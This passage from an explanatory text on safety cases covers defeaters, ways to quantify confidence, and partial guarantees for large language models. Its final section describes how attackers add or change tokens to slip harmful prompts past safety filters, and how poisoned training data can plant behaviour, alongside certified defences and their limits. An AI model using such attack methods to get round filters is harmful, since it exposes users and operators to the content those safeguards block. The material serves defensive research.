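2. A defeater of the main claim: "Resizing turns an equal shift into an unequal one."
3. A defeater of that defeater: "Resizing keeps an equal shift equal." The inspection of the program supports it.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the third statement an exact defeater because it is the exact negation of the second. If it is true, the second is false and the main claim stands. An ordinary defeater would not be enough, because it can only make its target unsupported, and an unsupported doubt still blocks the claim above it.

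Suppose a reviewer notices that the program rounds each average to a whole grey level. Rounding affects both the original picture and the brighter one, so a pixel can differ from an exactly equal shift by almost a full grey level, or about 0.004. The brightness proofs allow no noise, so they do not cover these rounding errors. The third statement therefore loses its support, the second is no longer refuted, and the main claim becomes unsupported again.

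The existing proofs that combine brightness changes with noise of up to 0.05 would cover the rounding, but there are far fewer of them. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, they exist for 194 images, compared with 1,073 without noise. New proofs with a noise limit of 0.004 would match the rounding more closely and might succeed for many more images.

In the purely eliminative view of Goodenough and colleagues, confidence consists of eliminated doubts, and a successful test has no value until someone can name the doubt it removes. Bloomfield and colleagues differ mainly in drawing confidence from the positive argument and using defeaters as a temporary tool for finding its flaws. They accept a case only when no active doubts remain, so they would treat a score of 8|10 as a sign of unfinished work rather than a grade. They do allow eliminative reasoning for individual steps, using exact defeaters.

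The positive form is easier to read because it explains why the system should work. Its weakness is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. The eliminative form counters that bias but can look more conclusive than it is. Refuting every listed reason why a system might be unsafe does not show that it is safe unless the list is complete.

### Objections to counting doubts

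No list of doubts is known to be complete, so a perfect score means only that the authors have eliminated every doubt they thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept this and reply that hazard analysis has the same limit. They also list incompleteness as a doubt. In the keypad example, one defeater is that the engineers have not identified all the relevant design errors. The engineers must then give evidence of who looked for doubts, what method they used, and which past failures they consulted. This evidence can make a missing doubt less likely but cannot rule one out.

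The score also counts all doubts equally, even though a shadow across a person on the runway matters far more than a possible mix-up of files. Graydon traces this problem to a change in what the score means. Cohen's scores were ranks, which cannot be added or subtracted. He ordered his tests by how likely each was to expose a false hypothesis, and each test also varied everything that the earlier ones had varied. Passing the third test therefore meant that the hypothesis had survived the three most important variables in combination.

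Cohen's version would be stricter for N₁. If the first test varied brightness, the second would have to vary brightness and contrast together. The contrast proofs hold brightness fixed, so they would not count as passing the second test.

Goodenough and colleagues replied, according to Graydon, that weights are not essential because developers would leave unimportant doubts off the list anyway. This reply is weak, because the doubts on the list can still differ greatly in importance. In their 2012 report, they had called relative importance an issue that needed further study.

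The same report shows that the score also depends on how the engineers divide up the problem. For example, a program has four blocks of code and two paths through them, and one successful test runs three of the blocks. The score is 3|4 with one doubt per block but 1|2 with one doubt per path, even though the evidence is the same and one doubt remains either way. Graydon recommends renaming the measure to avoid confusion with Cohen's, and telling developers and regulators that its validity still needs study. For a safety case, the practical answer is to publish the open doubts in order of importance and leave out the score.

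Reviewers can also disagree about which doubts matter and whether the evidence eliminates them. One reviewer might accept the risk of a fault in Marabou, while another might insist on proofs that a second program can check. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim stays unsupported until they resolve the disagreement. This is cautious, but it lets any reviewer block a claim, even over a far-fetched doubt. Safety case writers can reduce this problem by requiring a reason for each doubt and recording any disagreement that persists.

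BlackBerry QNX sells an operating system for safety-critical products and had written conventional assurance cases for it since 2010. The company used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification and found that the resulting case seemed more honest. This is the company's impression of its own work and does not show that the product became safer.

### Doubts from language models

Finding doubts takes time and imagination, and engineers tend to overlook the flaws in their own designs. Two groups have tested whether language models can help.

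In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, claims from two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covered the battery of a small drone. The prompt told the model to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the defeaters for one claim at a time. It included no examples or background on the system.

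Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with the human list. The model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%. The two researchers' ratings agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When asked for more ideas about the drone, the model also produced five plausible defeaters that the human list lacked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference, such as attacks by birds.

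Many of the defeaters the model missed challenged an assumption hidden in the claim. In one claim about the collider, the protection system monitors for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model assumed it was. The most important doubt about N₁ is of the same kind, namely whether an equal shift of every pixel is a fair description of changing light. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell from this study.

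Gohar and Lutz measured how many known doubts the model found, but not how many of its suggestions were worth reading. Viger (2025) addresses that question in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, where three reviewers assessed 171 machine-generated defeaters and eight practitioners used the method while working on assurance cases.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Generated defeaters that stated concretely what was wrong, where and why | about 52% |
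| Generated defeaters that were beyond repair, for example irrelevant or incoherent | about 5% |
| Generated defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | about 32% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only the model found | about 30% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only people found | about 23% |

The last two rows are the best argument for using both the model and the practitioners, since neither would have found all the doubts alone. The practitioners found the model's suggestions most useful as a check after their own first attempt. This order also keeps the model from influencing their thinking.

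Viger argues that the method is fairly safe because a model's mistake adds a false doubt, which takes time to check, but doesn't create false confidence. That is true of each suggestion, but the whole list can still create false confidence. A reviewer who has worked through fifty machine-generated doubts may believe that the search was thorough, even if the model and the engineers missed the same doubts.

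### Defeater Cards

A doubt is of little use to a later reviewer if nobody wrote down who raised it or why the team dismissed it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the form around six questions. A shortened card for the shadow doubt about N₁ might look like this:

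| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| What? | Attacks the claim that N₁ tolerates changes in lighting. A shadow darkens only part of the picture, while the proofs shift every pixel equally. |
| Why? | N₁ might label a half-shaded person as "negative". Severity: high. |
| Who? | Raised by a verification engineer, reviewed by a camera specialist and a pilot |
| When? | In direct sunlight, above all when the sun is low |
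| Where? | The classifier, on taxiways near buildings or other aircraft |
| How? | Prove stability for separate regions and test on photographs with shadows. Until then, use only under an overcast sky. Residual risk: shadows with shapes that the proof does not model. |

A full card also has a version number, a date, and space to record disagreements between reviewers. The date matters because an accepted risk may stop being acceptable, as doubt 10 would if N₁ became a product.

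Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for two systems, a drone that must avoid other aircraft and a set of DNA molecules that performs logical operations. The drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. When these sources disagree, it can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The card lists radar clutter as one cause, but the remedy only keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Because the card shows both on one page, a reviewer can see that the remedy addresses only part of the doubt.

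The proposal has had little testing. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards from seven systems, but they leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its case with minor doubts that are easy to eliminate and leaves out the serious ones, which can happen even when the card is neat. They suggest formal criteria for completeness, doubts drawn automatically from records of past failures, and assessment by outsiders.

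## How much confidence several kinds of evidence give together

Some engineers want a number for how strongly a decision-maker should believe the main claim of a safety case, which a list of open doubts does not provide. The number would help them decide whether to collect more evidence or which of two arguments is stronger. It has to combine very different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about some inputs, test results for others, and an expert's opinion of the specification.

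### Confidence in a claim and probability inside it

A safety case might claim that a system fails in at most one of every 10,000 uses. The failure rate is part of the claim and describes the system, while confidence is the degree of belief that the claim is true, given what we know. More tests can raise confidence from 90% to 99% without any change to the system.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past forecasts of this kind were wrong one time in 20, and nothing has changed since, we can have 95% confidence in the new one. That 95% is separate from any probability the forecast itself might contain.

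To estimate the overall risk, we need both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this, which in simplified notation is

*risk = c × r + (1 − c) × r′,*

where c is the confidence in the claim, r is the risk if the claim is true, and r′ is the risk if it is false. Suppose that we have 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.0001. If we know nothing about the system in the case where the claim is false, r′ could be as high as 1, and the risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%. Nearly all of this comes from the doubt about the claim. Halving the failure rate in the claim would hardly change the total, but halving the doubt would halve it.

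The confidence level of a statistical test allows for a lucky sample, but not for test inputs that differ from real use or an oracle that misses failures. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider an expert whose tests would give 99% confidence if their assumptions held, and who is 99% sure that they do. The expert's total doubt is then up to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. More tests of the same kind can bring this down to 1% but no further, because they don't reduce the doubt about the assumptions.

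### When every part has to be true

Many claims are true only if all their parts are. If dᵢ is the doubt about part i, and cᵢ = 1 − dᵢ is the confidence in it, two rules give the confidence in the whole:

- **Sum of doubts:** the confidence is at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).
- **Product:** if the parts are independent, the confidence is c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

For three parts with 90% confidence each, the first rule, which sums the doubts, gives at least 70%, and the second gives 72.9%. The first rule is valid however the parts depend on each other, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is zero, which is uninformative and doesn't mean that the claim is false.

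Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment claims that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline. The argument for this claim has three pieces of evidence, about detecting the attack, updating the safety case and removing the system, and four conditions on the reasoning. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence, and some doubt about the conditions, multiplying the confidences gave about 20% confidence in the claim, while the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero.

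They then calculated how much confidence each of the seven parts would need for 95% overall. The sum of doubts gives 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29%, and the product gives the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. They expect this level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the parts, and the fragment is only a small piece of a full safety case. With a hundred parts, the sum of doubts would require 99.95% for each.

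Both rules penalise thoroughness. If a team notices an eighth assumption and writes it down, the score falls, even though the argument always depended on that assumption and is now stated more honestly. A developer who has to reach a fixed score therefore has a reason to leave assumptions out. Scores from two safety cases are comparable only if both are similarly detailed.

### Two lines of evidence for the same claim

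Engineers call an argument multi-legged when each of two lines of evidence would be enough to support a claim on its own. The support fails only if both lines fail, so if they are independent, the combined doubt is the product of the two doubts. If each line has 10% doubt, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

A shared assumption changes this result drastically. Suppose that half of the doubt in each line, 5 percentage points out of 10, comes from one assumption that both lines need. If it is false, both fail together. If it is true, each line has some remaining doubt u, where 0.05 + 0.95u = 0.10, so u is about 0.053. The joint doubt is

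*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,*

or about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent lines. A third line with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.0%. It would help far more to check the assumption. If engineers could reduce the doubt about it from 5% to 1%, the two original lines would leave about 1.3%.

Different kinds of evidence often share assumptions. A proof may show that a program meets its specification, while testers use the same specification to decide which outputs are correct. For the runway classifier, the proofs and the accuracy figure depend on the same set of images. If photographs from new flights look different from those images, both become less relevant.

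Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through an example that combines a proof with a test. The proof shows that a program has no faults if its formal specification is right, and an expert has 10% doubt that it is. The test has 10% doubt from the limited number of trials and another 10% from its assumptions, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The proof alone gives 90% confidence, the test alone gives 81%, and the two together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

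They do not expect the two sets of assumptions to be independent in practice. If engineers discover that their tests misrepresented real use, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways, and perhaps wrote the wrong specification. By the same formula, if the probability that both sets of assumptions are false is 5% instead of 1%, confidence in the claim drops to 94.5%. If the two sets are always false together, confidence is 90%, so the test adds no confidence beyond what the proof gives.

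A single failure in testing also refutes a proof that the program has no faults. This leaves only the test results as evidence, though they may still be enough. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that 6,635 successes and one failure support 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. Without a failure, 4,603 successes would be enough.

With a partial guarantee, only a failure inside the verified region refutes the proof, and the proof adds evidence only for that region. If a proof covers 90% of use and random tests cover all use, engineers can multiply the doubt about the proof by the doubt about the tests for the 90%, but they have only the tests for the other 10%.

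### When more evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that, counterintuitively, a successful proof can make someone less confident. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show how uncertain quantities depend on each other. The quantities include whether the specification and the test oracle are correct, and the system's true failure probability. To be cautious, they assumed that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle would never report a failure.

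In one plausible example, the proof and the test each leave 12% doubt, and together they leave 4.5%. This is a real improvement, though independent lines would have left only 1.4%. But with other starting beliefs, the proof reduces confidence. The claim in this example is that the failure probability is at most 0.001:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
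| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example thinks the system has only about a 1% chance of being free of faults, even if the specification is correct. A proof would therefore succeed less than 1% of the time against a correct specification, but it would always succeed against a wrong one. This is why a successful proof raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, so the 10,006 tests lose much of their value.

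Passing tests can also reduce confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a perfect record suggested that the test oracle could not recognise a failure.

Littlewood and Wright found these examples by numerical search. They concede that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, and leave open whether real experts would ever hold them. They found no example in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence. They also proved that this can't happen in their model when the claim is that a system never fails.

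The examples are still useful in practice, because a surprisingly good result can be a sign that the check is faulty, as with SP1's empty theorem about SLTI. Auditors can test an oracle with planted errors, as they can a translation tool.

### Four structures for subclaims

The right formula depends on how the subclaims relate to the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby now distinguish several structures and no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. They found that both rules gave very low confidence in the main claim and took little account of the argument's structure. The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

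| Structure | Formula | Result | Partial guarantees it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each subclaim supports the whole claim in a different way | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 99.7% | A proof and random tests for the same region, with separate assumptions |
| Partitioned: each subclaim covers a separate part | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 86.5% | Proofs for regions that do not overlap |
| Contained: one subclaim already covers everything the others do | The largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 90% | A proof for contrast changes of up to 20% and another for up to 10% |
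| Cumulative: each subclaim builds on the ones before | c₁ × (c₂ given 1) × (c₃ given 1 and 2) | 76.1% | A chain of proofs from a chip's top-level specification down to its gates |

In the partitioned row, the weights w are 50%, 30% and 20%. In the cumulative row, confidence in the second subclaim is 89% if the first is true, and confidence in the third is 95% if the first two are true. The sum of doubts would give 55% for the same three subclaims. The choice of structure therefore matters far more than a few percentage points of confidence in any one subclaim, and a safety case has to justify that choice.

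Bloomfield and Rushby put this justification into a side condition and multiply the result by the confidence in that condition. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Combined as diverse subclaims, they give 99.5%. With 90% confidence that the two are sufficiently independent, the final figure falls to about 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This seems too low, because the test results would still support the claim if independence failed. If the side condition concerns only independence, the confidence is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

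The partitioned formula is also easy to misuse, because its weighted average can overstate confidence that the system will handle every hazard. One of their examples divides the risk between a first hazard (60%), a second hazard (30%) and everything else (10%), with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a sensible figure for the claim that the system will handle the next hazard it meets. But confidence that it can handle all three parts cannot be higher than 80%, the figure for the weakest part, and is 68.4% if the parts are independent. A claim that a property holds in every verified region also requires every part to hold, so it needs the product of the confidences or the sum of the doubts.

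Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for the contained structure except as a cautious fallback. If it is unknown how much two lines of evidence depend on each other, the confidence they give together is at least that of the stronger line.

The cumulative structure fits the cyberattack example. After allowing for the conditions on each piece of evidence, the confidences in detection, revision and removal were 48%, 81% and 56%. The confidence in each later step is conditional on the earlier ones succeeding, so the product of 21.8% is exact without assuming independence. A Bayesian belief network can represent more complicated dependencies, but someone has to design it for the particular argument.

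### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before testing. The test results then update the prior. Experts can rarely defend a complete prior. They may be able to say "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005", but not how the 99% is spread below that value or how bad the system might be in the other 1%. If an analyst fills in these details for convenience, the details chosen may determine the answer.

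Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the expert can defend. It considers every prior that fits them and reports the worst result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, published the approach in 2011. For the expert above, the worst prior puts the 99% at exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% at certain failure. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then

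*0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,*

about 21 times the rate that the expert was 99% sure of. Just 50 demands without a failure reduce this to 0.000573. A system that always fails could not have passed them, so the worst case for the 1% is now a failure probability of about 0.02, and even that has become less likely.

Further tests can never bring the result below 0.0005, because under the worst prior, the system is no better than the expert's claim. A proof can help if it lets the expert also defend a 50% belief that the program has no faults. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the formula of Bishop and colleagues then gives a worst case of about 0.00019, compared with 0.00050 without that belief. A partial guarantee justifies such a belief only for the verified region, so the calculation should cover only that region.

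When Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was being licensed in the early 1990s, the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stricter figure made it safe to treat the looser one as certain. Bishop and colleagues show that, without test results, treating it as certain would require 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure. Extensive testing after the licensing supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

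Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, published a general solution that also covers tests with failures. One of their examples asks how many demands a system has to face before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 correctly. They compare a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, with the worst prior that agrees with it about just three ranges of failure probability:

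| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If no failures occur, an assessor needs ten times as many demands with a method that doesn't rely on the uniform prior's exact shape within each range as with one that does. An assessor who uses the lower figure should therefore be able to defend that shape, even though people often choose a uniform prior because it seems to assume nothing.

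Salako and Muhammad also emphasise that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst prior for the next 46 demands differs from the worst prior for the next 1,000, so a team cannot reuse a cautious number from one safety case for a different claim. With some priors, a single failure makes the target impossible to reach, however many successes follow.

The paper's model assumes that the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. The paper cites earlier work by Salako and Zhao, which found that even small departures from this independence assumption can matter significantly. A camera that takes ten nearly identical pictures a second departs from the independence assumption by a lot.

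### The limit on very high reliability

In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* that testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that some industries require. The uniform prior shows the difficulty. After k demands without a failure, the probability that the next m also succeed is

*(k + 1) / (k + m + 1).*

If m is about the same as k, this probability is about one half, so a long record of success gives only even odds of an equally long one in future. Bishop and colleagues mention requirements of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some flight-critical airliner systems and 10⁻¹² for some railway signals. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours without a failure.

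A justified belief that the software has no faults would make the odds much better. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of this and claims nothing about the other 10%. Salako and Muhammad's formula then gives a probability of at least 97.4% that any long run without a failure will be followed by another of the same length. The probability of no further failure is at least 90% however long the software keeps running.

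This is probably the best argument for including a proof in a case for very high reliability. But the 90% must cover everything that could make the software fail, including errors in the specification or the compiler and whatever the proof left out. When a large share of use lies outside the verified region, nobody can defend such a figure for the whole system, and the 1993 limit still applies there.

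### The case against numbers

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2016), Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence. They varied the inputs in examples that the methods' inventors had published. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the implausible results this produced and reply to them.

In one type of example, 19 of an argument's 20 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence. Most of the methods still give high confidence overall, which could hide a fatal weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their own method starts with a check of the logic by reviewers, who would reject an argument with such a weak subclaim before anyone calculated a number. This is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but it relies on the reviewers rather than the formula to catch the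 weak subclaim.

In another example, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Dividing the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived because an argument usually divides naturally into parts. A stronger reply is to use weights. If the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original one, the result stays at 72.5%. The objection therefore applies to simple averages, which are suitable only when the parts are equally important.

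In the third example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but one method lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The objection doesn't apply to Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which multiplies by the confidence in the list, so its figure would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%.

These replies leave open where the initial confidences come from. Experts supply most of them, and several experts can make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists had repeatedly overstated their accuracy, even though laboratories around the world were checking each other's work. Bloomfield and Rushby report that surveys and interviews found little enthusiasm for quantitative methods among practitioners, and some participants doubted that a nuanced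 assessment could be "reduced to a number".

Words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the decision to go ahead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic, while engineers were seriously worried about the rubber seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby use both cases to argue that numbers can sharpen a decision or suppress good judgement, depending on what supports them.

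### When to report a judgement in words

A number is worth reporting if most of its inputs come from data and the team has examined how those inputs depend on each other. Even rough numbers are useful for comparisons within one argument. For example, a team could double its doubt about each assumption in turn to see which one affects the result most. Barrett and colleagues found credible confidence figures hard to produce, but concluded that trying to produce them can improve a safety case.

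A judgement in words is better than a number if the inputs are mostly opinions with no record of past accuracy, or if one shared assumption accounts for most of the doubt. It is also better for new kinds of harm, where nobody can list the possibilities, let alone give them probabilities. The judgement has to include the specific doubts, because "high confidence" alone is as vague as "fair chance".

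For the two lines of evidence with a shared assumption, a team could report "94.7% confidence". It could also write:

*A proof and 3,000 tests without a failure support this claim. Both rely on the same specification, which one engineer has compared with the published standard. If the specification is wrong, neither result supports the claim.*

The second version is longer, but it tells the decision-maker what to do next, which is to have someone else check the specification.

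## Partial evidence in safety cases for large language models

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks a token. Researchers can prove several kinds of statement about LLMs and the systems that contain them, all much narrower than "the model is safe".

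| Guarantee | What it covers | What readers may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate against changed tokens | A filter's verdict on harmful prompts to which an attacker adds, or in which an attacker changes, a few tokens | The model resists every attempt to get round its safety training |
| Certificate against changed training data | The joint output of a group of models after an attacker alters a few training examples | Nobody can plant bad behaviour through training data |
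| Statistical bound | How often a fixed system responds badly to prompts from a stated distribution | Users will see failures equally rarely |
| Differential privacy | The influence of one unit of training data | The model cannot reveal private information |
| Proof through interpretability | The accuracy of a tiny model on a simple task | Researchers can prove how large models behave |
| Verified software around a model | Which actions the software allows | Every allowed action is harmless |

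### Added or changed tokens

An attacker can add tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for a defence called erase-and-check. If the attacker can only add tokens at the end, the defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them. When the attacker has added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

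With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. This rate is the filter's accuracy on the unaltered prompts, so Kumar and colleagues needed no attacks to calculate it. An attacker can also reword the whole request, so the rate does not mean that 92% of attacks fail. A filter that flagged everything would score 100%, so a claim should also give the accuracy on harmless prompts. That accuracy was 97% for d = 20, measured in tests, not proven.

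The guarantee takes far more computation when the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. The defence needs 21 checks to cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, but would need more than 10²⁰ to cover 20 tokens scattered through a prompt of 100.

Another approach hides parts of the prompt at random. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a detector that receives many copies of a prompt, with each token masked with probability β. If an attacker changes d tokens, the masks cover all of them with probability β^d, and the detector then receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. If it flags a share p of the masked copies of the original prompt, it flags at least

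*p − (1 − β^d)*

of the copies of the altered one. Suppose p is 0.99 and the detector has to flag at least half of the copies. With β = 0.9, the guarantee covers up to six changed tokens, but the detector has to judge each copy from about a tenth of its tokens. With β = 0.5, it doesn't cover even one.

Chen and colleagues used random replacements instead of masks and certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end. Rewriting one sentence usually changes more tokens than that. Both results concern the detector's verdict, not the text a model then writes.

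Some guarantees also depend on how fragile the attack is. The original guarantee for the SmoothLLM defence assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks made of nonsense strings are much more fragile than attacks that rely on meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences, some with formal guarantees, against harmful requests in fluent language and found that none gave consistent protection.

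A certificate can cover changes to the training data instead of the prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses a group of models that vote on each token. In methods of this kind, each model is trained on a separate part of the data, so one altered example can affect only one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for a harmless token and 5 for a harmful one. Each altered example can narrow the gap of 65 by at most two, so an attacker must alter at least 33 examples to make the harmful token win. This guarantee doesn't apply to a single model trained on all the data, which is what developers usually release.

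### How often a model responds badly

*Lumos* (2025) gives a typical statistical claim, that the probability of a safe response to prompts from a stated distribution is at least 0.99. Testing 299 random prompts without a failure supports this claim with 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests.

The claim holds only while the system and its use stay the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives such a bound for models that check another model's output. The bound requires the generating model's weights, its method of picking tokens, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts to remain unchanged. A developer who edits one sentence of the system prompt may have to recalculate the bound.

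Testing one response per prompt can miss rare but harmful responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates proven bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt is acceptable. It explores the tree of possible responses, most likely branches first, and an automatic checker labels each finished response acceptable or unacceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.60 and the unacceptable ones 0.15, the remaining 0.25 belongs to unexplored branches, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.60 and 0.85.

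Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" if this probability is at least 0.9 and "risky" if it is lower. They tested the model Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Of these, 142 were safe, 54 were risky, and 104 remained undecided, so the true number of risky prompts is between 54 and 158. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 14% of the whole prompt distribution is risky. Their method gives no upper limit on this share because it counts undecided prompts as not risky.

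A prompt can also count as "safe" here while producing toxic text up to 10% of the time. Someone who sent such a prompt 20 times could have as much as an 88% chance of getting at least one toxic response.

These results hold for the exact weights, the model's unmodified probabilities, responses of at most 32 tokens, and one toxicity classifier. Each prompt took about two minutes, and longer responses take more time. The method also requires the probabilities of all next tokens, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

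Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether two reasoning models' final answers matched their preceding reasoning. In a coding task, when the checker accepted the code drafted in the reasoning, the final answer was still certified as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A safety case that cites evidence about a model's reasoning therefore needs separate evidence about the model's final answers.

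Ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful responses from a well-behaved model. The lower bound on the probability of harm is then zero, which holds trivially for any model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises this bound by steering the model towards harmful responses and correcting for the steering. A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but it cannot prove that a model is safe.

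### Differential privacy and the protected unit

LLMs can repeat passages from their training data, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can influence the trained model. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one unit, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of possible results, then

*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.*

Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that has this guarantee with ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a 1 in 1,000 chance when a particular unit is left out of the training data has at most about a 7.4 in 1,000 chance when the unit is included.

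The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For several units together, the standard rule multiplies ε by their number:

| What needs protection | Sequences | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | 1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| A one-sequence document that appears seven times | 7 | 14 | 1.2 million |
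| A person whose details appear in 50 sequences | 50 | 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

δ grows as well. These are worst-case limits, so a large number doesn't mean that the model will leak the data. It means that the guarantee no longer rules this out. A claim about differential privacy therefore has to name the unit as well as ε and δ.

A claim of differential privacy has to name the stage of training it covers. *VaultGemma* warns that some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. The resulting model is then private with respect to the fine-tuning data, but not the much larger pretraining dataset.

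### Tiny models and surrounding software

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network computes its answers. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used such explanations to prove minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network used in LLMs. The models' task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running a model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. Explaining how the model works allows a shorter proof.

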